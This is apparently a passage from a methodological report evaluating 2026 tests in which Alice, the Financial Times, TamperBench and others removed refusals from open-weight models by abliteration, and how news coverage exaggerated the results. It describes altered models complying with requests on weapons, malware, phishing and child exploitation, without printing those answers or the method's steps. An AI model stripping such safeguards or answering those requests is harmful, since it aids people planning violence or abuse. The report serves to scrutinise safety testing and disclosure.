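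Notifying a developer about an attack is more useful when the attack also works on a closed model that customers can fine-tune, because the company can still block it there. It is most useful before the weights are public, when the developer can still strengthen the protection or postpone the release. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, with limited access first, so that developers can respond to problems while they still control the model.

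If a model is already public, giving its developer a short, fixed notice period seems better than giving no notice or delaying publication with no set date. The tester can send the developer the findings, set a publication date, correct any errors and print the developer's reply. A few days may be enough for this. A longer wait makes sense only if someone can use the time to reduce the danger. Tech Against Terrorism notified companies of its findings, while Alice gave no notice before publishing.

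The published report should say who received notice, when they received it and what the tester changed afterwards. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the tester corrected an error or softened an unwelcome finding.

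## The Alice and Financial Times tests of 2026

In the spring of 2026, the security company Alice and the *Financial Times* each reported removing the safety protections from well-known open-weight models. Both used the same free tool, which automates abliteration. Alice asked six models the same questions before and after altering them, while the newspaper altered one model and described a few of its answers.

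### Who did what

Alice published its results on April 17 in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), a post by its co-founder, Iftach Orr. Orr reports that Alice gave the same 110 dangerous prompts to the original and altered versions of six models. The prompts covered biological weapons, chemical weapons, child exploitation, malware, phishing and violent extremism. The altered versions complied with 96% to 100% of the prompts. *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026), a longer account dated March, gives many of the details missing from the post, including the size of each model, the grader and the results for each category.

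The *Financial Times* followed on May 25 with an article that The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The *Financial Times* says it used the tool to remove the protections from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes "without any specialist hardware". The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. The article's only example is a question about the lethal dose of a poison.

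The most alarming answers in the article came from "a version of" Google's Gemma 3. It responded to a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room, wrote code to steal credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. The newspaper credits the tests to itself and Alice but doesn't say who altered or questioned this model. Alice is the more likely source, because it had altered a Gemma 3 model and tested similar subjects. But the newspaper could also have altered its own copy or downloaded one of the many altered copies available online.

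Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool, told the newspaper how widely people used it and said he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The article doesn't mention anyone checking this claim, the size of the model, or how he decided that the safeguards were gone. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* later tested four kinds of abliteration and found that one left a Gemma 4 model refusing more often than before. Weidmann's method may well have worked, but his claim that he removed the safeguards needs a measurement to support it.

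Alice also has commercial interests that the article doesn't mention. The newspaper calls it an "AI safety group", while NPR calls it an AI security company. Alice's website advertises its detection services beside Orr's post. It also advertises a partnership on the safety of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, one of which was among the six models Alice tested.

### The two accounts against the checklist

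The table shows how much of the information needed to check a tampering test appears in each account.

| Item | Alice | Financial Times |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | Names and sizes, but no file hashes | Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, without sizes |
| Who altered it | Alice | The newspaper for Llama 3.3, not stated for Gemma 3 |
| Hardware used to alter it | "A single consumer machine", not described | Nothing "specialist", not described |
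| Search budget | The tool's default settings | Not stated |
| Questions | Number in each category, with eight examples | A few examples |
| Grader | A language model, plus a manual audit | Not stated |
| Baseline | The same 110 prompts | Original Llama 3.3 refused, no figures; nothing for Gemma 3 |
| Capability retention | Not measured | Not stated |
| Accuracy of answers | Not measured | Not stated |
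| Repeats | None reported | Not stated |

The lack of repeat tests matters less here than it would in a test of a defence, because one successful alteration shows that a protection can fail.

Another team still could not rerun the test exactly from Alice's longer account, because it omits most of the questions, the version of the tool and the answers. Alice had good reason to withhold many of the answers.

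### Which Llama 3.3?

The size of the newspaper's model determines how impressive its result is. Meta's model card, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*, lists only one size for Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. In *Meta AI release Llama 3.3*, Willison (2024) linked to a compressed version of 43 gigabytes and hoped to run one on his laptop, which had 64 gigabytes of memory. Whether such a laptop counts as "specialist hardware" is debatable, and altering a model can take more memory than running it.

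There is also a smaller Llama 3.3 that Meta's model card doesn't mention. *Meta* (2025), a page from the model reseller OpenRouter, lists an 8-billion-parameter version released in May 2025. Meta offered it through its online service. In December 2025, a user obtained the weights through that service's fine-tuning feature and posted them on Hugging Face as *Llama 3.3 8B Instruct*. The user quotes Meta's terms of service, which refer to a downloadable 8-billion-parameter version. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up only about 16 gigabytes. The newspaper could have used either size of Llama 3.3, or it could have meant Llama 3.1, which Alice tested in an 8-billion-parameter version.

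The Financial Times's reported time of under ten minutes makes the larger model less likely. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) ran the same tool on models of roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters, and each took between 30 and 110 minutes on powerful data-centre processors. Altering a 70-billion-parameter model in under ten minutes on ordinary hardware would be a remarkable improvement. Ten minutes is easier to believe for the smaller model, especially if the newspaper ran a shorter search. Readers can't assess the claim without knowing the model's size, the computer used and the number of attempts.

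Alice's claim about speed raises the same difficulty. Orr says Alice altered all six models on one consumer machine in less than an hour in total, an average of under ten minutes each, and two of the six have 24 and 30 billion parameters. A newer version of the tool or a shorter search might explain the speed, but Orr gives neither the version nor the number of attempts. Alice questioned the altered models on rented cloud servers, some of which had the same kind of data-centre processor that Young used.

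Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, went further in the NPR report and said that anyone with the internet and a laptop costing about $400 could run the tool. That may be true for a small model, but it is very unlikely to be true for every model in Alice's test, because the 24-billion-parameter model takes up about 48 gigabytes before compression.

### What Alice measured

The table gives Alice's results for each model, counting compliant answers out of 110.

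| Model and size (billions of parameters) | Developer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30 | NVIDIA | 0 | 110 |
| Gemma 3, 12 | Google | 4 | 106 |
| Qwen3, 8 | Alibaba | 5 | 109 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, 24 | Mistral AI | 11 | 108 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | Meta | 12 | 106 |
| Dolphin 3.0, 8 (control) | Independent developers | 63 | 107 |

Compliance among the first five models rose from 32 of 550 answers (5.8%) to 539 (98.0%). Alice included Dolphin, a Llama model that its developers had already trained to drop its safety restrictions, as a control. Orr counts Dolphin among the "six model families" and writes that the baseline models "consistently refused" dangerous prompts, but Dolphin refused only 47 of 110.

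Alice's category figures pool all six models, so including the control distorts them too. Before alteration, the models complied with 32 of 120 malware requests, more than in any other category. Orr suggests this is because malicious code resembles legitimate security tools. But Dolphin alone could account for 20 of the 32, which would leave 12 compliant answers out of 100 for the five protected models. Across all categories, Dolphin gave 63 of the 95 compliant answers before alteration.

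Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers as refusals, partial answers or compliance. Many altered models opened with a warning and then gave the requested content, so a search for refusal phrases might have misclassified their answers. Orr says that Alice also audited the 1,320 answers by hand, which strengthens the test, but he doesn't report how many verdicts the audit changed.

Alice counted partial answers as refusals, so the compliance rates after alteration are conservative. This also makes the original protections look stronger, because an original model that gave some harmful material still counted as refusing. Orr doesn't say how many answers were partial.

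The limit of 512 tokens per answer, roughly 400 words of ordinary English, may also have affected the results. To count as compliance, an answer to a malware request had to contain functional code, and an answer to a phishing request had to contain a ready-to-use web page. Longer programs would have been cut off partway, and Orr doesn't report running any of the code. The verdicts therefore probably mean only that the code looked right to the grader and the auditors.

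Ten of the prompts concerned child exploitation, and Alice counted an answer to these as compliant only if it contained sexual content involving minors. Orr says the tests ran in isolated cloud environments. He doesn't say what legal advice or authority Alice had for generating and keeping these answers.

### How precise the figures are

If the 110 prompts were a random sample of similar requests, Gemma's 106 compliant answers would give a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 99% for its compliance rate. Nemotron's 110 out of 110 would give a one-sided lower bound of about 97%. The difference between these scores, the lowest and highest in the test, could easily be due to chance. The two models differed on four prompts, and Nemotron complied with all four. If neither model were more compliant than the other, all four differences would go in the same direction one time in eight.

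Results for individual categories are less certain. All six altered models complied with every request about phishing, chemical weapons and malware. Each of these categories had 20 prompts, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on any one model's compliance rate is about 86%. Child exploitation had only 10 prompts, so although Nemotron complied with all of them, its lower bound is about 74%.

None of these bounds accounts for the choice of prompts. Alice wrote direct, unambiguous requests, which a protected model can easily recognise and refuse. If the purpose of the requests had been less obvious, the models might have complied more often before their protections were removed, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2, and the rise in compliance after removal would then have been smaller. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, changing the source of the prompts reversed one result. The newer of two Gemma models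 seemed harder to alter with one group of methods when the test included a collection of malicious-code requests, but easier when it used only the public test sets.

Orr also claims in the post that the strength of a model's original safety training seems to have "no effect" on its resistance to abliteration. All six altered models scored within four points of each other, so there was almost no variation in which to detect such an effect. The longer account includes only the more cautious statement that the pattern deserves further study.

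### Whether the answers were any use

Orr acknowledges that Alice measured compliance, not whether the answers were correct or usable. The post is less cautious, saying that a teenager could immediately get detailed instructions for making fentanyl and that altered models readily explain how to build a dirty bomb. Alice's six categories didn't include drugs, and Orr lists radiological weapons among the subjects Alice didn't test.

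The *Financial Times* likewise doesn't say whether the answers it received were correct. Toxicology references typically list lethal doses, so even a correct figure would add little to what a poisoner could already find. The example illustrates the loss of a refusal but gives little evidence of increased danger. The Gemma 3 examples could be more serious, but the article describes them too briefly to tell.

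Neither test measured how much of their ordinary ability the altered models kept. Young tested several abliteration tools and found that the changes in scores on school mathematics problems ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8. The largest loss was 26.5% in relative terms, which implies a fall from about 71% to 52%. That loss would exceed TamperBench's 10% limit if the limit applied to mathematics. Two of the tools changed the score by less than 0.3 points on average across three models, so serious damage is avoidable. CTC Sentinel (2026) warns that abliteration is less predictable in the largest models and often degrades their performance.

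Alice's altered models can't have been badly broken, because the grader and the auditors found that nearly all their answers substantially met the request. The models may still have lost some accuracy or skill, and such a loss would matter most on difficult technical questions.

### Lack of notice, and the companies' replies

Alice did not notify Meta, Google or GitHub, which hosts the tool, before sharing its findings with the newspaper. Orr's post had been public for more than five weeks when the article appeared, so the companies could already have known about the results. Notifying them would have done little to prevent misuse, but they might have caught some errors or gaps, such as the description of Dolphin in the post.

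The Financial Times printed responses from Google and GitHub. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it rigorously evaluates its open models before launch. It gave no figures and didn't dispute the finding. GitHub said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, but allows code that could be used to develop malware or exploits because such code has educational value and benefits security work. GitHub's response covers attack tools in general but doesn't directly address a tool for removing a model's refusals.

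Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said it assesses its open models' capabilities before release and withholds any version it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. For open-weight models, that assessment is useful only if Meta considers how the model would behave without its refusals, which the tests show are easy to remove. The article does not say whether Meta does this.

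The article does not mention that Meta's model card for Llama 3.3 says the model should run with additional safeguards and not on its own, although anyone with a private copy can ignore this advice. It also omits that Meta's acceptable-use policy for the model forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Read literally, this could cover the newspaper's own test. The policy makes no explicit exception for journalists or researchers, and the article does not report any objection from Meta on these grounds.

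### How far other research supports the finding

Alice's test is good evidence that one free tool can remove nearly all refusals of direct harmful requests from several popular models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. The Financial Times test is one example of a non-specialist organisation using the tool successfully, but it isn't enough to establish a compliance rate or how quickly the tool works in general.

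Alice's finding of 96% compliance for Llama 3.1 8B has the strongest support from other testers. Dombrowski and colleagues and Tech Against Terrorism also found that this model refused very little after abliteration. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a study in which the best of 96 attempts succeeded 99% of the time on this model. These testers used different questions and scoring, so a quirk of Alice's prompts or grader is unlikely to explain its result.

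Results for newer models are much less uniform. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, also by Young, used a later version of Alice's tool to alter older and newer models from several developers, then tested them on 972 harmful prompts. After the same type of abliteration, one newer model had a refusal rate 37 percentage points higher than its predecessor's, so it still refused at least 37% of the prompts. With a more recent method, the largest such gap was 34 points.

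Young limited how much each alteration could change a model's responses to harmless prompts, and an attacker who accepted more damage might have removed more refusals. Alice reports no comparable measure of damage, so the gap between its 98% and Young's lower figures may partly reflect different limits. Young also made only 100 attempts for each model and method, and an attacker could make more. The results are still evidence against Orr's broader conclusion that safety training is "a removable configuration", at least if that means removable by one tool at its default settings.

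Nor do Alice's figures show how dangerous the altered models are, since two models with the same compliance rate can differ greatly in capability.

Orr recommends several defences, including training models to resist changes to their weights. That may help less against abliteration than he hopes, because developers designed much of this training to withstand fine-tuning. In the study that found 99% success on the undefended Llama model, abliteration succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on versions defended against fine-tuning.

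## How findings change in press coverage

Most people learn about tampering tests from news stories, press releases or client alerts, which often describe a stronger result than the testers reported. Five changes are common. Writers extend a result from the models tested to open-weight models in general. They describe the loss of refusals as the loss of all protections. They present what a model did in a test as something criminals are already using it for. They treat a model's compliance with a harmful request as proof that it can help someone cause harm. And they leave out limits that the testers stated. Repeating a finding in more outlets adds no evidence about a model, because every version relies on the same test.

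### The May 2026 story, retold

The law firm Akerman summarised the *Financial Times* and Alice tests in an alert for its clients. The table compares some of the alert's wording with that of the original reports.

| Subject | Original reports | Akerman's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Developers affected | Meta and Google in the newspaper; four other developers in Alice's own test, none of them OpenAI | "Meta, Google, OpenAI, and others" |
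| What the tool removed | Refusals | "all safety protections" |
| Computer | Nothing "specialist", not described | "only a standard laptop" |
| Altered Llama 3.3's answers | One example, about the lethal dose of a poison | Lethal doses of "biological agents", and "functional malware" |
| Ability after alteration | Not measured | "retains its full capabilities" |
| Meta's policy on catastrophic risk | Described by a person close to the company | Meta "pointed to" it |

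The laptop appears only in the alert's opening summary. Further down, Akerman repeats the newspaper's vaguer claim that the journalist needed no specialist hardware. Someone shortening the story probably replaced that phrase with a more concrete one. The change matters because an ordinary laptop could not hold the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, and the newspaper did not give the size of its model.

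The newspaper reported that the altered Gemma 3 wrote code to steal credit card details. Akerman reports this too, but also says Llama 3.3 produced malware and calls it functional, although the newspaper did not report running any code. The claim about Llama 3.3 seems to have come from the Gemma 3 result.

Akerman correctly attributes the tool's popularity figures to the tool's author, and it correctly explains that abliteration does not work the same way on closed models, whose protections run on the developer's servers. Its practical advice, such as finding out whether employees use altered models, doesn't depend on its errors.

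A technology trade site made a more serious change by reporting that modified versions of Meta's and Google's models "are being used to generate dangerous content", including blueprints for biological weapons. The examples came from the tests, which showed only that someone could use the models this way, although criminals may well be using altered models.

The NPR report carried by WXXI News was more careful. It explained that it is hard to measure how people use models on their own computers, and it called the evidence of misuse anecdotal. In one example, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. The report attributed the claim to the group that had found it and did not present it as a confirmed plot.

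Small qualifications can disappear when someone rewrites a careful story. NPR reported that removing a model's refusals "can take as little as a few minutes". Puresource News, retelling the report, described the tool as "completing the task in minutes", which presents the shortest time as the typical one.

### Waterloo's 21 "leading" models

Exaggeration sometimes starts in a university's own announcement, before journalists report the findings. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo announced the TamperBench results by saying that "all 21 leading open-weight AI models tested could be modified" to bypass their protections. The number is correct, but "leading" is hard to defend because none of the 21 has more than 8 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, released a few weeks earlier, has 2.8 trillion.

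The 21 models are also less varied than readers might expect from the number. All of them come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and 11 are versions of Llama. Five of those 11 are copies of a single Llama model that researchers had hardened against tampering, so they are hardly among the most popular models, although the release describes all 21 that way. Eight others are base models, which have had no refusal training, yet the release says the team could tamper with all 21 "despite their built-in safeguards".

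A quotation in the release makes the misunderstanding more likely. Rambhatla, the Waterloo professor, says that leading open-weight models are often not far behind the best closed ones. This is reasonable for the largest open-weight models, but a reader who has just learned that the team tested 21 "leading" models will naturally assume that she means those 21.

The release also says that people can strip protections "with alarming ease". TamperBench's worst-case scores do not show how easy a typical attempt would be. It may be easy, since each attempt on a small model takes little computing power.

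Hossain, who led the study, says more cautiously in the release that current defences "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a public model will stay safe, and the results support this. The broader claim about leading models may also be true, because other researchers have removed refusals from much larger models, but TamperBench doesn't show it. The university could have avoided overstating the finding by writing "21 small open-weight models".

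### Kimi K3 and "without pushback"

In their July 2026 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI wrote that Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development" or offensive operations during their tests. The Decoder reported this and added that the model had assisted with both "without pushback". That claim is slightly stronger because it implies that the model never objected, and the institutes gave no count of objections. The phrase does not appear in CAISI's August 12 update of the assessment, although an earlier version may have included it.

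In *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*, Callahan (2026) put "without pushback" in quotation marks and presented it as part of the assessment, so a reader would take it for the institutes' own verdict. Callahan also wrote that the safeguards had failed to recognise or block the intent behind the prompts. In the assessment, the institutes did not explain why the safeguards failed or state whether the prompts expressed any malicious intent.

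Park (2026), in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, departed furthest from the original finding, with a subheading stating that the evaluation had found "no safeguards against offensive use". A safeguard can fail on one kind of request and work on another, as GLM-5.2's did, and the institutes published no test of how Kimi K3 responds to openly malicious requests. Park's opening paragraph is closer to the original because it describes safeguards that "fail to block" offensive operations.

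Press coverage can also change a finding's emphasis. The institutes noted that success on their simulated network attack was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models", because four closed models had already completed it and Kimi K3 now had too. The Decoder wrote that only a small group of models could complete it. Both descriptions fit the same five models, but the institutes' point was that the ability was spreading.

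These articles kept some important caveats. The Decoder explained that the institutes had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards and that the simulated network had no active defence. Callahan mentioned that the findings were preliminary and had wide margins of error, but left out the disabled US safeguards, so readers can't tell that the US scores are for a version of those models that ordinary customers don't get.

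TechInformed reported in a single sentence that Kimi K3 completed a "deliberately vulnerable" range in one of ten attempts, after the evaluators had given it initial access to the network. Because that sentence included the main limits, an editor shortening the story would have had trouble cutting them without also cutting the result.

### Tech Against Terrorism's pilot

The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism has run two editions of a benchmark on terrorist misuse, and press coverage of them shows nearly every kind of change. It published the pilot on July 1, 2026. According to its press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the testers covered 27 models and 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on their list. Each request was a single question in English with no follow-up. Some requests declared harmful intent, some gave no purpose and others claimed to come from a researcher.

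The models refused fully in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content, which the organisation calls hedged compliance. A search for refusal phrases would have missed many of those. Compliance was 17% when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. The models refused about 80% of requests involving explosives, but only around a third of those involving edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms.

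Two of the 27 models were abliterated, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Tech Against Terrorism used copies that other people had altered and posted online, so it could not be sure that abliteration was the only change.

The main finding was that around a third of responses gave "usable uplift". That figure combines two abliterated copies with 25 ordinary models, much as Alice's totals included its control. If every model received the same number of requests and the abliterated copies gave usable help about 95% of the time, the rate for the ordinary models would be about 28%. That is slightly lower, and it is a better estimate for models as their developers released them.

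The press release is also unclear about the size of the test. It describes testing 27 models "against almost 2,500 single-shot prompts", which could mean that many prompts for each model. Adam Hadley, the organisation's director, has said elsewhere that there were nearly 2,500 responses in total, or roughly 90 per model. The release does not describe the grader or give its error rate.

Tech Against Terrorism calls the results a conservative floor and adds that "the real-world risk is higher". A test with such simple questions gives a lower bound on what the models will say, but not on the risk of attacks, which also depends on whether people use the models for this purpose and whether the answers help them.

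The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) covered the pilot and introduced three errors. In one, it defined a single-shot prompt as one in which the tester first shows the model an example of the task, but in the pilot the term meant one question and one answer. The error makes an easy test look like one in which the testers coached the models.

The article also states that the benchmark "has found the industry has already facilitated deadly attacks". A benchmark cannot show this, and the claim comes from a separate list of public incidents that Tech Against Terrorism maintains. The list covers more than 30 cases, at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The National linked all 11 tools to one of those cases, a car bombing in New Delhi, but ChatGPT is the only AI tool mentioned in the passage it quotes about the bombing.

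### Whether "uplift" means handing over what was asked

In the pilot, uplift meant help beyond what a web search would easily provide. Tech Against Terrorism says it tested this by running equivalent searches with an automated agent, collecting what a competent person could find in a similar time, and grading the difference. Hadley accepts that a confident but wrong answer provides no uplift.

The second edition, published in October, used a different description. According to CBS News, the October test measures whether a model "hands over what was asked" and leaves open whether anyone could use the answer. A model can hand over what was asked without providing uplift, for example by repeating an encyclopedia entry that a search would have found. A vague answer could provide uplift if it contains one hard-to-find fact, even if it leaves most of the question unanswered. Neither edition measured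 what people could do with the answers.

Comparing the two editions also reveals very little about whether models improved in the three months between them, because the models, the questions and apparently the scoring all changed. In the pilot, models complied with 17% of requests from users who declared a harmful purpose. In October, declared terrorists got a usable answer just under 2% of the time. A reader who treats the editions as one series could take that drop as an enormous improvement.

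### The October results

LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the organisation tested 162 models in the second edition and ranked 134 of them. Press accounts give different but compatible numbers of requests. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* describes more than 200 requests in three rounds. The user declared terrorist intent in one round, presented the request as part of a covert operation in another, and claimed to be a safety researcher in the third. Other outlets report 627 requests, which is 209 in each of three rounds.

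CBS News reports that a model failed if it gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scored below 90 out of 100. Under that rule, 81 of the 134 models (60%) failed. Another 51 gave some useful advice, and two passed provisionally. LBC reports that both were Anthropic models.

This is a very strict pass mark, and a single lapse is enough to fail. Suppose that 300 of the requests concern mass-casualty subjects and that a model fully answers one in 300 on average. Its chance of failing is

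$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{300}\right)^{300} \approx 63\%$$

With only 100 such requests, the same model would fail about 28% of the time, so a longer test fails more models even if they are no worse. The arithmetic is the same if the one in 300 is a grader's mistake, so it is important for people to check the answers that cause a model to fail. A strict rule can still make sense for mass-casualty weapons, where even one good answer may be unacceptable, but it makes the number of models that fail a poor guide to how often models help.

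The pass mark is also why a model can score high without passing. The ordinary version of Falcon3-7B, a small model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, scored 99, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 97. If LBC is right that only two Anthropic models passed, neither of these did.

For that reason, Llama's fall from 97 to about 3 after abliteration is much more informative than the altered copy's failure. The same applies to the 13 abliterated models in the test, all of which failed. Thirteen models are also too few to support a claim about every abliterated model. If they were a random sample of those online, the result would be consistent with up to about a fifth of such models passing (one-sided 95% bound), although that many passes would be surprising given how strict the test is.

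Tech Against Terrorism sent its findings to the companies it named on October 8, and the first stories appeared the next day. Meta told CBS News that it evaluates its models and forbids harmful uses. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face welcomed the benchmark as "one signal amongst many" but objected to some of the recommendations, which include keeping abliterated models out of public repositories. He also argued against treating "abliterated" as a synonym for "harmful", because refusals can also block useful work.

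The organisation asks governments and developers to fund independent benchmarks, and its own would presumably qualify, so it has an interest in how its results look. Hadley says running the benchmark costs about $500, so another group could afford to repeat the work if it had the questions.

### How the October results travelled

Two outlets described the same 134 models very differently, and neither was wrong. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) counted the 81 models that failed. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) also counted the 51 in the middle group and reported that "all but two" had given useful information.

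The word "likely" in The National's headline is misleading. A model was likely to give at least one useful answer across 627 requests, but any particular request was unlikely to succeed. The success rate was under 2% when the user claimed to be a terrorist and 16.9% when the user claimed to be a researcher. The article corrects the headline by giving both rates. It also reported that 81 models gave a complete answer, although under the failure rule some could have failed on their score alone. UA.News' *Test finds dangerous responses in 132 of 134 AI models* repeated the counts but changed "useful" information to "dangerous responses".

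TechCentral.ie's *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* rounds up the failure rate in its headline but gives the correct figure of 60% in its first sentence. Two-thirds of the 134 models would be 89, eight more than the 81 that failed.

Three in five of all the ranked models failed the terrorism-related tests, and so did every abliterated model, meaning one whose safeguards researchers had removed. *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish-language story from the Turkish news service Anadolu Agency, wrongly combined these findings, reporting that three in five models failed after their safeguards had been removed. The error makes both ordinary and altered models look safer than they were.

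The agency's English story, which The Express Tribune carried, distinguished the two findings but credited the original report to "CBC News" instead of CBS. Yeni Şafak's *Most AI models fail terrorism safety tests* has the same mistake. This shared error suggests that the two articles have a common source and shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Yeni Şafak also described the altered Llama as "refusing none" of the requests. Its score of about 3 suggests that it still refused a few, since 0 would presumably mean no refusals.

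CBS News reported that abliterated copies of popular models appear online less than three days after release. ENTER.CO reported that the average in 2024 was more than 24 days. The National turned the three-day figure into a finding that people can strip safety measures from leading models "within three days", as if the work took that long. CBS News reports that abliterating a smaller model takes minutes, so the delay mostly reflects how soon someone starts the work.

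LBC went furthest in turning test findings into claims of misuse, reporting in its headline that extremists strip safety controls from chatbots "to help plan terror attacks and radicalise children". The article describes one such chatbot, which a self-described National Socialist had altered and was selling for $14.88. Hadley says he fears a "Nazi coach on call", but the headline presents this as fact.

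CBS News reported that, apart from that one chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models. CBS did not explain how this was consistent with the organisation's list of more than 30 incidents. The statement may cover only the tested models or their altered copies, whereas the list includes plots in which people used ordinary commercial services. To their credit, the short articles in The Express Tribune and TechCentral.ie both kept the statement about evidence, but they left out the other limit, that the benchmark doesn't measure whether a person could act on the answers.

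CBS News gave the fullest account of the test, including its pass mark and both limits. But it still described abliteration as leaving a model "completely stripped of its guardrails". Abliteration removes refusals but does not undo the filtering of training data.

### Counting altered models and downloads

Stories about abliteration often include a figure for how many altered models exist, and the published figures differ by a factor of eight.

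| Figure | What it counts | Date | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3,500 | Models made with one particular tool | May 2026 | The tool's author |
| Over 6,000 | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face | 2026 | NPR |
| Over 29,000 | Hugging Face repositories that advertise a model as uncensored or without safeguards | Late September 2026 | Tech Against Terrorism |

These figures are consistent because each covers a broader group than the one before. The tool is one way to abliterate a model, and abliteration is one way to produce a model its maker would call uncensored. Dolphin, for example, belongs only in the broadest group because its developers trained it not to refuse, without abliterating it.

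The number of repositories can also exceed the number of altered models, because people often post one model several times in different compressed formats, and each copy can have its own repository. Nor does a label prove how a model behaves. Some of the 29,000 may still refuse many requests, and others may be too damaged to use. Readers also can't work out from the table how fast the number of altered models is growing. The rise NPR reported, from about 600 abliterated models in 2024 to over 6,000, is better evidence of growth because it uses the same category on the same site, although some of it could come from people labelling their models more consistently.

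Download counts are even harder to interpret. The tool's author says people have downloaded models made with it 13 million times, or about 3,700 times per model on average. A few popular models probably account for most of those downloads. One person may download several models, or the same one repeatedly, and a company's servers may download a new copy every time they restart. But someone who downloads a model once can share it with any number of people without adding to the count.

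In Alice's own post, Orr confuses downloads with people and with models. The opening summary refers to thousands of altered models with "millions of downloads", but the title is "Millions Download Dangerous LLMs", and a few paragraphs later he writes of "millions of open-source models recently downloaded". Only the summary uses the kind of figure that Hugging Face publishes, and that figure doesn't show how many people have an altered model or what they do with it.
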